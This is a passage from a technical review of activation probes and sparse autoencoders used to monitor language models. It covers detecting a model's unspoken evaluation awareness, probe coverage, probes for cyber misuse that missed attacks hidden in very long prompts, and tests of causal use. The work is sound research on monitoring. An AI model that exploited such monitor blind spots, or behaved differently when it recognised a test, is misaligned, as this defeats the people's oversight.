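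No method worked on all four datasets, and some of the high scores are doubtful. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. The researchers also scored 12 neutral directions. At this position, the 95th percentile of those scores was 0.692, higher than the best probe's median of 0.661. Across all ten probes and 11 positions, 8 of the 110 medians exceeded the neutral 95th percentile for their position, and chance would produce five or six.

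Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods are not yet reliable detectors of unspoken evaluation awareness. This is a fair conclusion about methods built on one model and then applied to a retrained version of it, but the retrained model may still have a readable signal.

The 95% confidence interval for the remarks probe is 0.470 to 0.553 on EvalAwareBench and 0.465 to 0.590 on Triggers. These intervals rule out all but a weak signal along the probe's direction, so small samples don't explain the failures. On EvalAwareBench, however, the best Jacobian Lens and Activation Oracle readings were clearly above chance at the same position, so that position probably held some information about the marker that the probe missed.

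One possible reason is that the retraining moved the relevant direction. The retraining can't have made the old directions irrelevant, because the prompt-pairs direction still influenced the marker. Pushing activations along it towards "evaluation" raised the marker rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 40.8%. Yet the same direction predicted the marker no better than chance on three of the four test datasets.

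The marker is also an imperfect label for recognition. It appeared on 72.4% of the prompts that the original model had described as test-like, and on 16.5% of the others. But it appeared on only 10.6% of the prompts where the original model had remarked that the user was trying to test it, compared with 23.7% of the rest. The marker therefore mainly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. A probe that correctly detected suspicion about a user's motives would score badly against it. A probe could score well by detecting exam-like wording, as in the format test described earlier.

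Chance may also affect the labels, because the researchers used one answer per prompt. They justify this by showing that the marker's overall rate was stable across eight repetitions. On 200 BBH prompts, the rate's standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points. It would be expected to be 3.4 if every prompt had the same independent chance of a marker, so the same prompts must usually have received it. On EvalAwareBench, the standard deviation was 1.9, close to the 2.3 expected under the same assumption. The set of prompts that received the marker there may have varied a good deal between repetitions, and no method can predict this variation from activations recorded before the answer.

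A probe trained on the retrained model's own activations, with the marker as its label, would help separate these explanations. If it succeeded on a dataset it wasn't trained on, that would mean the information was available and the borrowed probes had the wrong direction. But it might detect that the model is about to write § rather than that it recognizes a test.

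## Measuring coverage of inputs and activation space

A positive control shows how well a method detects a property on the inputs used for the control. It gives no information about layers, directions or kinds of input that the study never sampled, so readers also need to know the study's coverage to judge how far a result extends.

### Four kinds of coverage

A study can have good coverage of one kind and poor coverage of another.

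| Kind of coverage | What to record | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Every property tested, and where the list came from | The suite tests for deception but not for sycophancy |
| Kinds of input | The number of examples of each language, format, length and topic | No prompt is longer than 10,000 tokens |
| Layers and token positions | Every place the probes read | The probe reads the end of the prompt, but the property appears during the answer |
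| Directions and magnitudes | Which directions the activations span, and how strongly they express the property | Every positive example is an extreme one |

A study can include every concept, language and layer of interest and still leave most of their combinations untested. Three concepts, five languages and four layers give 60 combinations, but testing only five of these is enough to include each concept, language and layer at least once.

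A concept may be easier to read from high-magnitude activations than from moderate ones. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) reports that transformers concentrate reliable concept signals in the highest activations. A researcher who collects only mild examples of a concept may therefore miss the activations where it is easiest to detect, and one who collects only extreme examples may overestimate how well the probe will do on mild ones.

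### Why a percentage of dimensions is a poor measure

Researchers who test neural networks as software have long looked for a single measure of coverage. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. In three networks that classify handwritten digits, 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons. Different thresholds and networks could explain the difference, which is one reason not to compare these percentages between studies. According to the same paper, testing can still reveal unusual behaviour after coverage has reached 100%.

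Later measures also take into account the size of each neuron's activation. One, described in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), divides the range of each neuron's values on the training data into k equal sections and counts how many sections the test inputs reach. If the range runs from −1 to 4 and k is 5, test values of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.5 reach two of the five sections, for a coverage of 40%. This is more informative than recording only whether the neuron was active, but it still treats every neuron and every section as equally important. A 2019 study found limited correlation between coverage and robustness (*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*).

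A more basic flaw in counting coordinates is that one activation is usually non-zero in every coordinate, so a single input could "cover" all 4,096 dimensions while spanning only one direction.

Counting directions avoids this error but doesn't account for how unevenly activations vary. Suppose 96 directions have variance 100 and the other 4,000 have variance 1. Inputs that covered only the 96 would cover 2.3% of the dimensions but 71% of the variance. The share of variance isn't a safe measure either, because a network can depend on a low-variance direction, as Lampinen and colleagues' small networks did for their harder task. Neither percentage can show whether a suite has covered the directions the model uses.

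### Where the training data stop

A linear probe learns nothing from its data about directions that its training activations don't span. With one activation per input, 590 inputs span at most 590 of 4,096 dimensions. To see what happens in the remaining 3,506 or more, split the probe's weights into a part inside the span and a part perpendicular to it:

w = w_in + w_out

For every training activation h, w_out·h = 0, so w_out does not affect the probe's training predictions, and the training data do not determine it. A penalty on the squared length of w sets w_out to zero. Without a penalty, ordinary gradient descent leaves w_out at its starting value, because each update is a weighted sum of training activations.

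A toy example in three dimensions shows the effect. All the English training prompts have a third coordinate of 0. In French, the concept appears only in the third coordinate, with positive examples at (1, 1, 3) and negative ones at (1, 1, −3). A penalised probe gives both the same score, so its AUROC on French is 0.5. An unpenalised probe that started with a weight of 0.1 on the third coordinate would have an AUROC of 1, and one that started at −0.1 would have an AUROC of 0. None of these results would show whether the model represents the concept in French.

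A researcher can check for this problem without new labels by measuring how much of each new activation lies outside the span of the training activations. If this share is much larger than for held-out examples of familiar kinds, more of the new activations than usual has no effect on the probe's output. The probe can still fail when the share is small, because the relation between concept and activation can also change inside the span.

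Random sampling easily misses rare kinds of input. If a kind makes up a fraction p of the traffic, the chance that n random inputs include none of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a kind of input makes up one input in 1,000, a sample of 590 inputs has a 55% chance of including none of that kind. A sample needs about 2,995 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. With 20 such kinds, a sample of 2,995 would include all of them only about 36% of the time.

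These calculations assume that the researcher knows how common each kind is. The Good–Turing estimate needs only a sample sorted into kinds. The chance that the next input belongs to an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. If 12 kinds appear once among 590 inputs, about 2% of future traffic probably belongs to kinds missing from the sample. The estimate depends on how finely the researcher divides the inputs into kinds.

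### How far one kind of input covers another

Leaving a kind of input out of a probe's training data does little harm if the probe still works on that kind. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, preprint, October 2026) measures when this happens for probes of three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

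The test data consist of 6,462 conversations from 14 distributions, each counted as one kind. The four kinds for high-stakes situations include medical transcriptions and records of an assistant calling software tools. The six kinds for instruction following each contain a different failure, such as refusing a harmless question or contradicting a document the user supplied. Four language models wrote training conversations for the probes, and Checkervarty tested training sets of 10 to 590 conversations. The main results are for the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT, with three smaller models as a check. Because the probes process every token, the limit of 590 dimensions doesn't apply.

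When the generating models received a description of every kind, 80 training conversations worked nearly as well as 590 for two of the concepts. The smaller set lowered the AUROC by at most 0.024 for high-stakes situations and 0.055 for harmful replies. For instruction following, it lowered the AUROC by 0.076 to 0.208, depending on which model wrote the data.

To find out why, Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with

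A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUROC after n samples, L the starting level, U the level the curve approaches and k its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of samples at which the probe has made half of its eventual gain. It is not the number needed for a finished probe. If m is 10 and k is 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes 90 samples.

For each test distribution, Checkervarty then compared three training sets: samples of the distribution's own kind, a mixture of all kinds, and the mixture without the distribution's own kind. Three statistics summarise the results:

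- R is the half-gain size for the mixture divided by the half-gain size for the distribution's own kind. If the kinds substitute freely for one another, R is 1. If they don't, R is about equal to the number of kinds, because only that fraction of the mixture helps.
- G is the gain in AUROC from the mixture without the distribution's own kind, as a share of the gain from the full mixture.
- The transfer AUROC, T, is the score of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the other kinds in the same set.

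The table gives medians for the generated samples and, as a check, for what Checkervarty calls "real" samples, which are drawn from the same sources as the test data.

| Concept | Samples | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
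| Harmful | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Instruction | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Each kind of instruction failure was about as easy to learn as the kinds within the other concepts. On generated samples, instruction following needed about 1.6 times as many samples as the other two concepts when the samples were of the right kind, but almost ten times as many when they came from a mixture of kinds. Checkervarty attributes 79% of this gap, and 66% of the gap on real samples, to poor transfer between kinds, measured on a logarithmic scale.

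Transfer can also work in only one direction. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusal did little better than chance on the other instruction failures, but training on the other failures gave 85% of the usual gain on refusals.

The geometry of the activations didn't predict these differences well. The directions for different kinds were about as close to perpendicular for high-stakes situations as for instruction following, but the direction for one high-stakes kind separated generated examples of another with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for instruction following. Counting distinct directions would therefore not have shown how many kinds a study needs.

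### Choosing breadth or depth

These results support including at least a few examples of every known kind and then using transfer to decide how many more to collect. When transfer is high, extra samples of any kind help with the rest. When it is low, each kind needs its own supply. Checkervarty proposes a rule for K kinds:

estimated R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For instruction following, with six kinds and a T of 0.59 on real samples, the estimate is 5.1. Multiplying it by the 17 samples needed for one kind gives a half-gain size of 87 for the mixture, close to the measured 75. On generated samples, the same calculation gives about 33, but the measured figure is 117. The rule would be most useful to researchers with no real data, but they would have to apply it to generated samples, where it is least reliable.

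Generated samples may make transfer look better than it is because they come from the same writer. When Checkervarty tested the same probes on the evaluation data instead of other generated samples, the median AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.80 for high-stakes situations, from 0.86 to 0.73 for harmful replies and from 0.80 to 0.66 for instruction following. The ranking of the concepts stayed the same.

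Broad coverage also requires knowing which kinds of input exist. Checkervarty used knowledge of the test data to write the descriptions of these kinds. When the generating models received only a general definition of instruction following, the average AUROC at 590 samples was 0.71, compared with 0.84 for the detailed descriptions. With one of the generating models, the AUROC fell from 0.778 at 80 samples to 0.712 at 590, so a larger set didn't make up for the missing kinds. Even the probes trained on general data benefited from some information about the test sources, because Checkervarty used examples from those sources to decide when to stop training.

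Three concepts are too few to show how common each pattern is. The transfer statistics appear to come from only one of the four models. Many of the fits are also imprecise. For about a third of the learning curves that rose, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten.

The findings also suggest that random sampling is inefficient for rare kinds of input. Writing or searching for ten examples of a rare kind takes much less work than drawing thousands of inputs at random, provided that someone has thought of that kind.

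### Long prompts in production

Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini shows that a probe can fail badly on a kind of input missing from its training data. They trained most of their probes for cyber misuse on short prompts and tested them on attacks inserted before, after or between large collections of code. Ordinary long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long prompts in training | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
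|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | No | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | No | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | No | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Yes | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention, highest short window | No | 3.03% | 1.23% |

An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and learns the weights. The version in the last row computes this average within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

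The activations probably contained the information needed to detect the missed attacks. The two linear probes are trained the same way but combine the scores of individual tokens differently at test time. The probe that uses the highest moving average caught nearly all the attacks missed by the probe that uses the overall average, though it also raised many more false alarms.

Researchers can therefore close some gaps by changing the probe instead of adding data. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. The windowed probe did nearly as well without training on any long prompts. But its designers knew that long prompts were a problem, and a change made for length might not help with an unfamiliar language or topic.

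A probe can also perform poorly on kinds of attack it was trained on. The windowed probe missed 26% of the test attacks that were spread over several turns of conversation, even though the training data included such attacks. Many of the study's results have wide error bars, so small differences between the better probes may be due to chance.

### Replies the monitored model did not write

Researchers often train probes on replies from other models or from people, because the monitored model rarely produces the behaviour they want to detect. A model may compute different activations when it reads someone else's lie than when it writes its own, so input coverage also depends on who wrote the text.

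In *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (2026), Kirch, Dower and colleagues studied how well probes generalise when trained on off-policy text, meaning text that the monitored model did not produce. According to Checkervarty's summary, the effect of the data generation method varies greatly between behaviours and is largest for those defined by a response's intent rather than its surface form. Kirch and colleagues also conclude that probes may need much more diverse training data to work in a new domain.

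Many of Checkervarty's test replies are templates or come from existing datasets, so good transfer between them doesn't show that a probe would recognise a harmful reply while the monitored model was writing it.

### Can sparse autoencoders fill the gaps?

A fixed list of concepts can't include a concept that nobody thought of. Sparse autoencoders, which need no such list, offer a possible remedy. A common version computes

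a = max(0, W₁(x − c) + b₁) and x̂ = W₂a + b₂

where x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and a the list of feature values, usually much longer than x. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁, b₂ and c are learned. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ·(sum of the feature values)

The second term keeps most features at zero on any one input. *Position* (2025) explains this choice by noting that a dataset may contain very many concepts but a single sentence or image contains few.

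Sparse autoencoder features haven't generally improved detection of concepts that researchers already know. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they chose the best of several ordinary probes on validation data, then repeated the choice with sparse autoencoder probes as an extra option. In the standard setting, with plenty of balanced data, the extra option won on 14 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. Adding the option also gave no average benefit when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced.

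The autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression when the inputs changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts, and it was inactive on the French phrase itself. A researcher who saw only English examples could easily have labeled the feature too broadly.

These tasks all came with labels, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether autoencoders can reveal concepts missing from a list. Using autoencoders to find faulty datasets comes closer. In a post about research at Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a feature for question marks that separated harmful from harmless prompts. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, and they are unsure whether they would have noticed this without the autoencoder.

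Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults but showed that simpler methods could find them too. In a dataset of human and AI text, one of the best features responded mostly to full stops, because the AI texts more often ended with one. An ordinary logistic regression probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation. Another feature led the researchers to grammatical errors in sentences that a standard dataset labels as correct, and logistic regression identified such sentences as well.

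On the sentences whose original labels seemed wrong, the single feature was more accurate than logistic regression. This advantage is hard to interpret because the researchers selected exactly the sentences on which fitting the original labels would reduce accuracy. Across all sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

### What a learned dictionary leaves out

Sparse autoencoders also have limited coverage because their features depend on the text used to train them. Smith and colleagues probed Gemma-2-9B for harmful intent in user prompts. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on new datasets and new jailbreak attempts, while probes that used a few autoencoder features did worse. Training the autoencoder further on the model's chats closed about half the gap.

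Replacing the activations with the original autoencoder's reconstructions lowered a linear probe's score by only 0.002 on held-out data of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on the new data. An autoencoder that seems nearly lossless on one distribution can therefore discard information that matters on another.

A feature's boundary can also be right for the training data but wrong elsewhere. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes separating a concept within a dataset from approximating it in the whole activation space. Suppose a feature is active whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1, and the data contain cats near 2 and dogs near 0. The feature separates cats from dogs perfectly, but foxes near 5 would also activate it, as would anything else above 1.

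Researchers with a list of known concepts can measure how many of them an autoencoder captures. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this for a model of satellite data by counting the classes that at least one feature could detect with an AUROC of 0.60 or more. The model's original coordinates covered 151 of 159 classes, principal components covered 153, and the autoencoders covered between 111 and 146. Each autoencoder was trained only once and the model isn't a language model, so the exact gap may not hold for other training runs or for language models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a learned dictionary contains everything in the original activations.

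The features an autoencoder learns also often change with the random seed or training settings, as *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens behaved much like one trained on 500 million, but that autoencoders trained on more data recovered the same features more reliably. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another run would produce the same features.

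Unstable features aren't necessarily false. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) suggests that many concepts lie on curved surfaces, and that features can divide a surface in several equally valid ways, as two maps can divide a country into different regions. On this view, researchers should look for groups of features that together describe a surface, and the number of features would be a poor estimate of the number of concepts.

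A more promising use is to compare two sets of inputs. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines feature activation coverage as the share of task-relevant features active in a reference dataset that are also active in a new dataset. For language model training data, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with task performance.

Researchers could apply the same measure to probe inputs, using a sample of real traffic as the reference. If the traffic activates 200 relevant features and the probe inputs activate 150 of them, coverage is 75%, and researchers could look for inputs that activate the other 50. Li and colleagues didn't test whether adding such inputs makes probes generalise better.

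Coverage also depends on how many examples a feature needs to count as covered. Li and colleagues require only one, far fewer than the 7 to 17 samples per kind at which Checkervarty's probes had made half their gain. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), for a different purpose, excludes features that fewer than 20 prompts activate. It also found that the same number of prompts activated a smaller share of features in deeper layers than in the first, so researchers should compare coverage figures only within a layer. Even a score of 100% applies only to features that the autoencoder has learned and that the reference traffic activates.

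## Testing whether the model uses the structure

Even a sensitive probe with broad coverage can't show that the model uses what the probe detects, so the next step is to intervene. The usual interventions are removing a direction, steering along it, and patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

### Removal, steering and patching

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1. Removal subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

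h′ = h − (v·h)v

Afterwards v·h′ is zero, so a linear probe that reads v gives every input the same score. But zero isn't always a neutral value. In the toy example of film reviews, the average favourable activation was (3, 1), the average unfavourable one was (1, 2), and the probe's direction was (2, −1). Removing this direction turns (3, 1) into (1, 2) and leaves (1, 2) unchanged, so the favourable average now matches the unfavourable average. Setting the component along v to its average value instead moves both to (2, 1.5), halfway between their original positions.

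Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

Patching runs the model on a donor input A, stores an activation, and inserts it at the same place during a run on another input B. The researcher can copy the whole activation or only its component along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the second version as

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

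| Intervention | Prediction if the model uses the direction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The behaviour weakens or disappears, and unrelated abilities survive | A change of equal size along random directions |
| Steering | The behaviour becomes more common as α grows and rarer when α is negative | A random direction of equal length |
| Patching | The output changes to fit the donor input | An activation from an unrelated input |

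Steering tests whether pushing along a direction is enough to change the behaviour, and removal tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction. The forum post *A necessity check for linear safety probes* says that researchers often stop once steering works. Removing a direction the model uses may still change nothing, because the model may represent the same feature elsewhere or another component may take over. The post therefore goes too far when it argues that a removal with no effect shows the model wasn't using the direction.

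When a removal test uses a random direction as its control, the two removals can change the activation by very different amounts. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, so removing it changes the activation by under 2%. If the component along the probe's direction is 20% of the length, removing it may do more damage simply because the change is larger. A fairer control moves each activation along a random direction by the same distance that removing the probe's direction would move it.

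A direction can easily outperform even a fair random control. *Finding features in transformers* reports that pushes along difference-of-means directions took effect at much smaller sizes than pushes along random ones. Such a result shows that the model is sensitive to the direction, but a confound's direction could pass the same test. Steering along the directions of likely confounds would help to distinguish the intended feature from a confound.

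### Decoding without use

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probing units with removing them in four image classifiers. For each class, they sorted a layer's units into 16 equal groups by average activity and by selectivity, meaning how much more a unit responded to that class than to others. They fitted a probe to each group, then set the group's outputs to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

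Probes worked best on groups of units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other classes. Removing a group did the most damage when the group was both selective for the class and highly active. Removing the units that responded more to other classes had no effect on recognising the class, even though probes could read the class from those units.

Part of this mismatch may come from the test. Hayne and colleagues measured damage only on pictures of the class itself, where units that respond more to other classes may already be close to zero. Those units could still help keep the network from labeling a sparrow as a junco, but this measure would miss that effect. Setting a unit to zero also changes a highly active unit more than a less active one, so the method itself partly creates the link between activity and damage. The study is good evidence that probe accuracy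 doesn't predict the effect of this kind of removal, but weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the other units.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probes with patching in language models that complete rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", the model might end the second with "night". In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the second rhyme from the activation at the line break, so the model appears to plan the rhyme before writing any of the second line.

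To test whether the model uses the structure, Ma and Rui replaced its activations with those from a donor prompt whose first line ended in a word with a different rhyme, such as "fear". The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the donor's word when they replaced activations in all layers at one position.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
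| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model whose rhymes depended on the activation at the line break. In this model, the position that controlled the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads, which reproduced about 90% of the effect of the best single-layer patch at the line break, while random sets of heads had no effect. Replacing the last word's activation with zeros, or with an activation from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the donor's rhyme, so disruption alone doesn't explain the successful patches.

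The other models may still use the line break to some extent. When Ma and Rui patched only that position, it conflicted with the original last word, which was still available and which the model could have followed instead. A researcher could test whether the line break holds a usable backup copy of the rhyme by erasing the rhyme from the last word and checking whether the model still keeps the original rhyme. The published rates for the zero-vector control don't measure this, because they count only switches to the donor's rhyme.

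A model can also fail to report information that a probe can easily decode. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked it which sentence had been altered. They also trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt.

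| Training stage | Layer of the added vector | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Chance is 11.1%. The first row shows the most dramatic result, but that model was so early in training that it may not have learned to answer questions at all. The last row is more informative because its model could do the task well when the vector entered at layer 0. When the vector entered at layer 6, the probe was right and the model wrong on at least 45% of trials.

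The trace is present even without training. With the vector at layer 0, the same probe reached 37.2% on the untrained network, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. Rubin and colleagues therefore argue that a model's success at locating a perturbation is weak evidence that it can generally inspect its own computation. They didn't intervene on the probe's direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses that direction when it answers correctly.

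### When removing a concept removes something else

Removing a direction tests the model's use of a concept only if the direction represents that concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that training a probe often yields a different direction. They study a method that repeatedly fits a new probe for the concept and projects out the probe's direction.

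Suppose a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another. The unwanted concept is the presence of negation words such as "nobody" or "never", which are common in contradictions. In a toy version, the first coordinate of an activation represents contradiction and the second represents negation. Two examples with negation lie at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two without it lie at (−1, −1) and (1, −3).

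The second coordinate separates the two groups perfectly, with the nearest examples 1 unit from the boundary. But a probe along (1, 1)/√2 puts every example 1.41 units from its boundary. A probe that maximises this margin will therefore use the second direction, (1, 1)/√2, and logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution. This probe uses the contradiction coordinate even though it gains no accuracy from it. Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the task's features also predict the concept among the examples nearest the boundary.

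Projecting out the probe's direction gives the following result.

| Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| No contradiction, no negation | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| No contradiction, negation | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Contradiction, no negation | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The first two examples are now identical, so the classifier can't separate the contradiction from the other example. The last two still differ in negation, so the representation still encodes negation. A classifier that reads only the first coordinate gave both contradictions a score of 1 before the removal and now gives them 0 and 2, so removing negation has made its output depend on negation. A second round of removal would send all four examples to (0, 0).

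Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained on data in which the concept did not vary, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. Correct removal should not have affected these "clean" classifiers. But on the contradiction task, repeated removal reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance in every dataset where negation and contradiction were correlated. On two tasks with tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

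Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the unwanted concept. The researchers stopped the removal at the first drop in accuracy. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, changing a sentence's length then shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. A different method penalises the classifier during training if a probe can detect the concept. This also left the concept partly in place, and it made a classifier that hadn't used the concept start using it.

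These failures undermine amnesic probing, a method that treats a drop in performance after removal as evidence of use. The clean classifiers' performance dropped too. A researcher can use such a classifier as a negative control by running the same removal on it and checking that nothing changes. Kumar and colleagues also propose a score for how far a classifier depends on the concept:

ψ = |1 − accuracy of the classifier / accuracy of a clean classifier|

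Both accuracies come from examples that break the usual correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. If the classifier gets 60% of these right and a clean one gets 80%, ψ is 0.25.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Unsupervised methods avoid the bias of a labelled probe, but they can also find structure that the model never uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe how the activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. The post argues that any method that studies one layer's activations in isolation, such as PCA or a sparse autoencoder, is likely to find features of the activations.

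One of its examples is a model that receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent. If every data point happens to lie on a complicated curve, the activations will follow a curve too. An autoencoder could divide this curve into many neat features, even though the model's computation doesn't depend on the curve.

As a second example, suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder trained to keep as few features active as possible will tend to learn four features, one for each combination, because then only one is active at a time. Two would be active if colour and shape had separate features. The activations alone can't show whether the later layers use the combinations or use colour and shape separately.

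In a third example, a layer of ten units computes the square of a number, and the next layer reads only one weighted sum of their activations. The activations also vary in other directions as a by-product of the calculation. Neither PCA nor an autoencoder uses information about which direction the next layer reads.

One reader objected in the comments that interventions can identify a feature that has no effect on the output. Apollo replied that this gives some evidence of causation but can't distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction that merely lies close to it. Another reader argued that knowing that a model represents "red square" is useful, even if the model computes with "red" and "square" separately. Apollo answered that individual neurons also contain all the information, broken down differently, and that the whole task is to recover the model's own features from its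 later computations. The reader replied that autoencoder features, unlike neurons, may at least be in terms people understand.

Apollo's examples show that a mismatch is possible, but not how common it is in large language models, and Apollo doesn't present its post as a decisive argument.

Experiments with sparse autoencoders give the argument some support. In *Finding features in transformers*, pushes along autoencoder directions mostly had the same effect as pushes along random directions. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the feature's associated words match the tokens that activate it, and the output score measures whether intervening on the feature makes those words more likely. Few features scored highly on both, and features in earlier layers mainly detected input patterns. The model may still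 use a feature with a low output score, because later layers may use it to compute something other than its associated words.

### When an intervention creates its own effect

Interventions can also mislead, because they can produce activations that never occur naturally. In the toy example, film reviews scored between −1 and 6. Steering the activation (3, 1) by four times the direction (2, −1) gives (11, −3), which scores 25. The model's response to such an activation may be poor evidence of how it handles reviews. A researcher can reduce this risk by using the smallest change that has the intended effect and checking that the model's other abilities remain intact.

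Patching along a direction seems safer because it copies a value that did occur in another run. Makelov and colleagues show that it can still mislead, using a small network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Of the three coordinates, the first varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

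Suppose the network is running on x = 1, with hidden activation (1, 0, 1), and the donor input is 5, with (5, 0, 5). Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant coordinates, gives

(1, 0, 1) + 2·(1, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the patch had replaced the signal. Yet patching either the first or the second coordinate alone doesn't change the output. The difference in the disconnected coordinate has activated the dormant one. The patched activation has the same component along the direction as the donor's, so checking that this component is in the natural range wouldn't reveal the problem. The combination of coordinates is unusual, because h₂ is never 2 in an ordinary run.

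Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model was given sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and it had to predict "Mary". They searched for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, then patched in its value from a sentence with the names swapped. A successful patch lowers the model's preference for the correct name, and a fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

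They searched an MLP layer and the residual stream. Earlier work had found that the MLP layer, a block of neurons, contributed little to this task. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

| Patched part | Fall in preference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
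| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole layer had the opposite effect to patching the direction. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. The first check is easy to run on an MLP layer, because the layer's output matrix determines which directions are disconnected from the output. In this layer, the disconnected directions span at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions.

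The same problem affects attempts to locate where a model stores facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, that made it name the wrong city for a landmark, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stores the fact.

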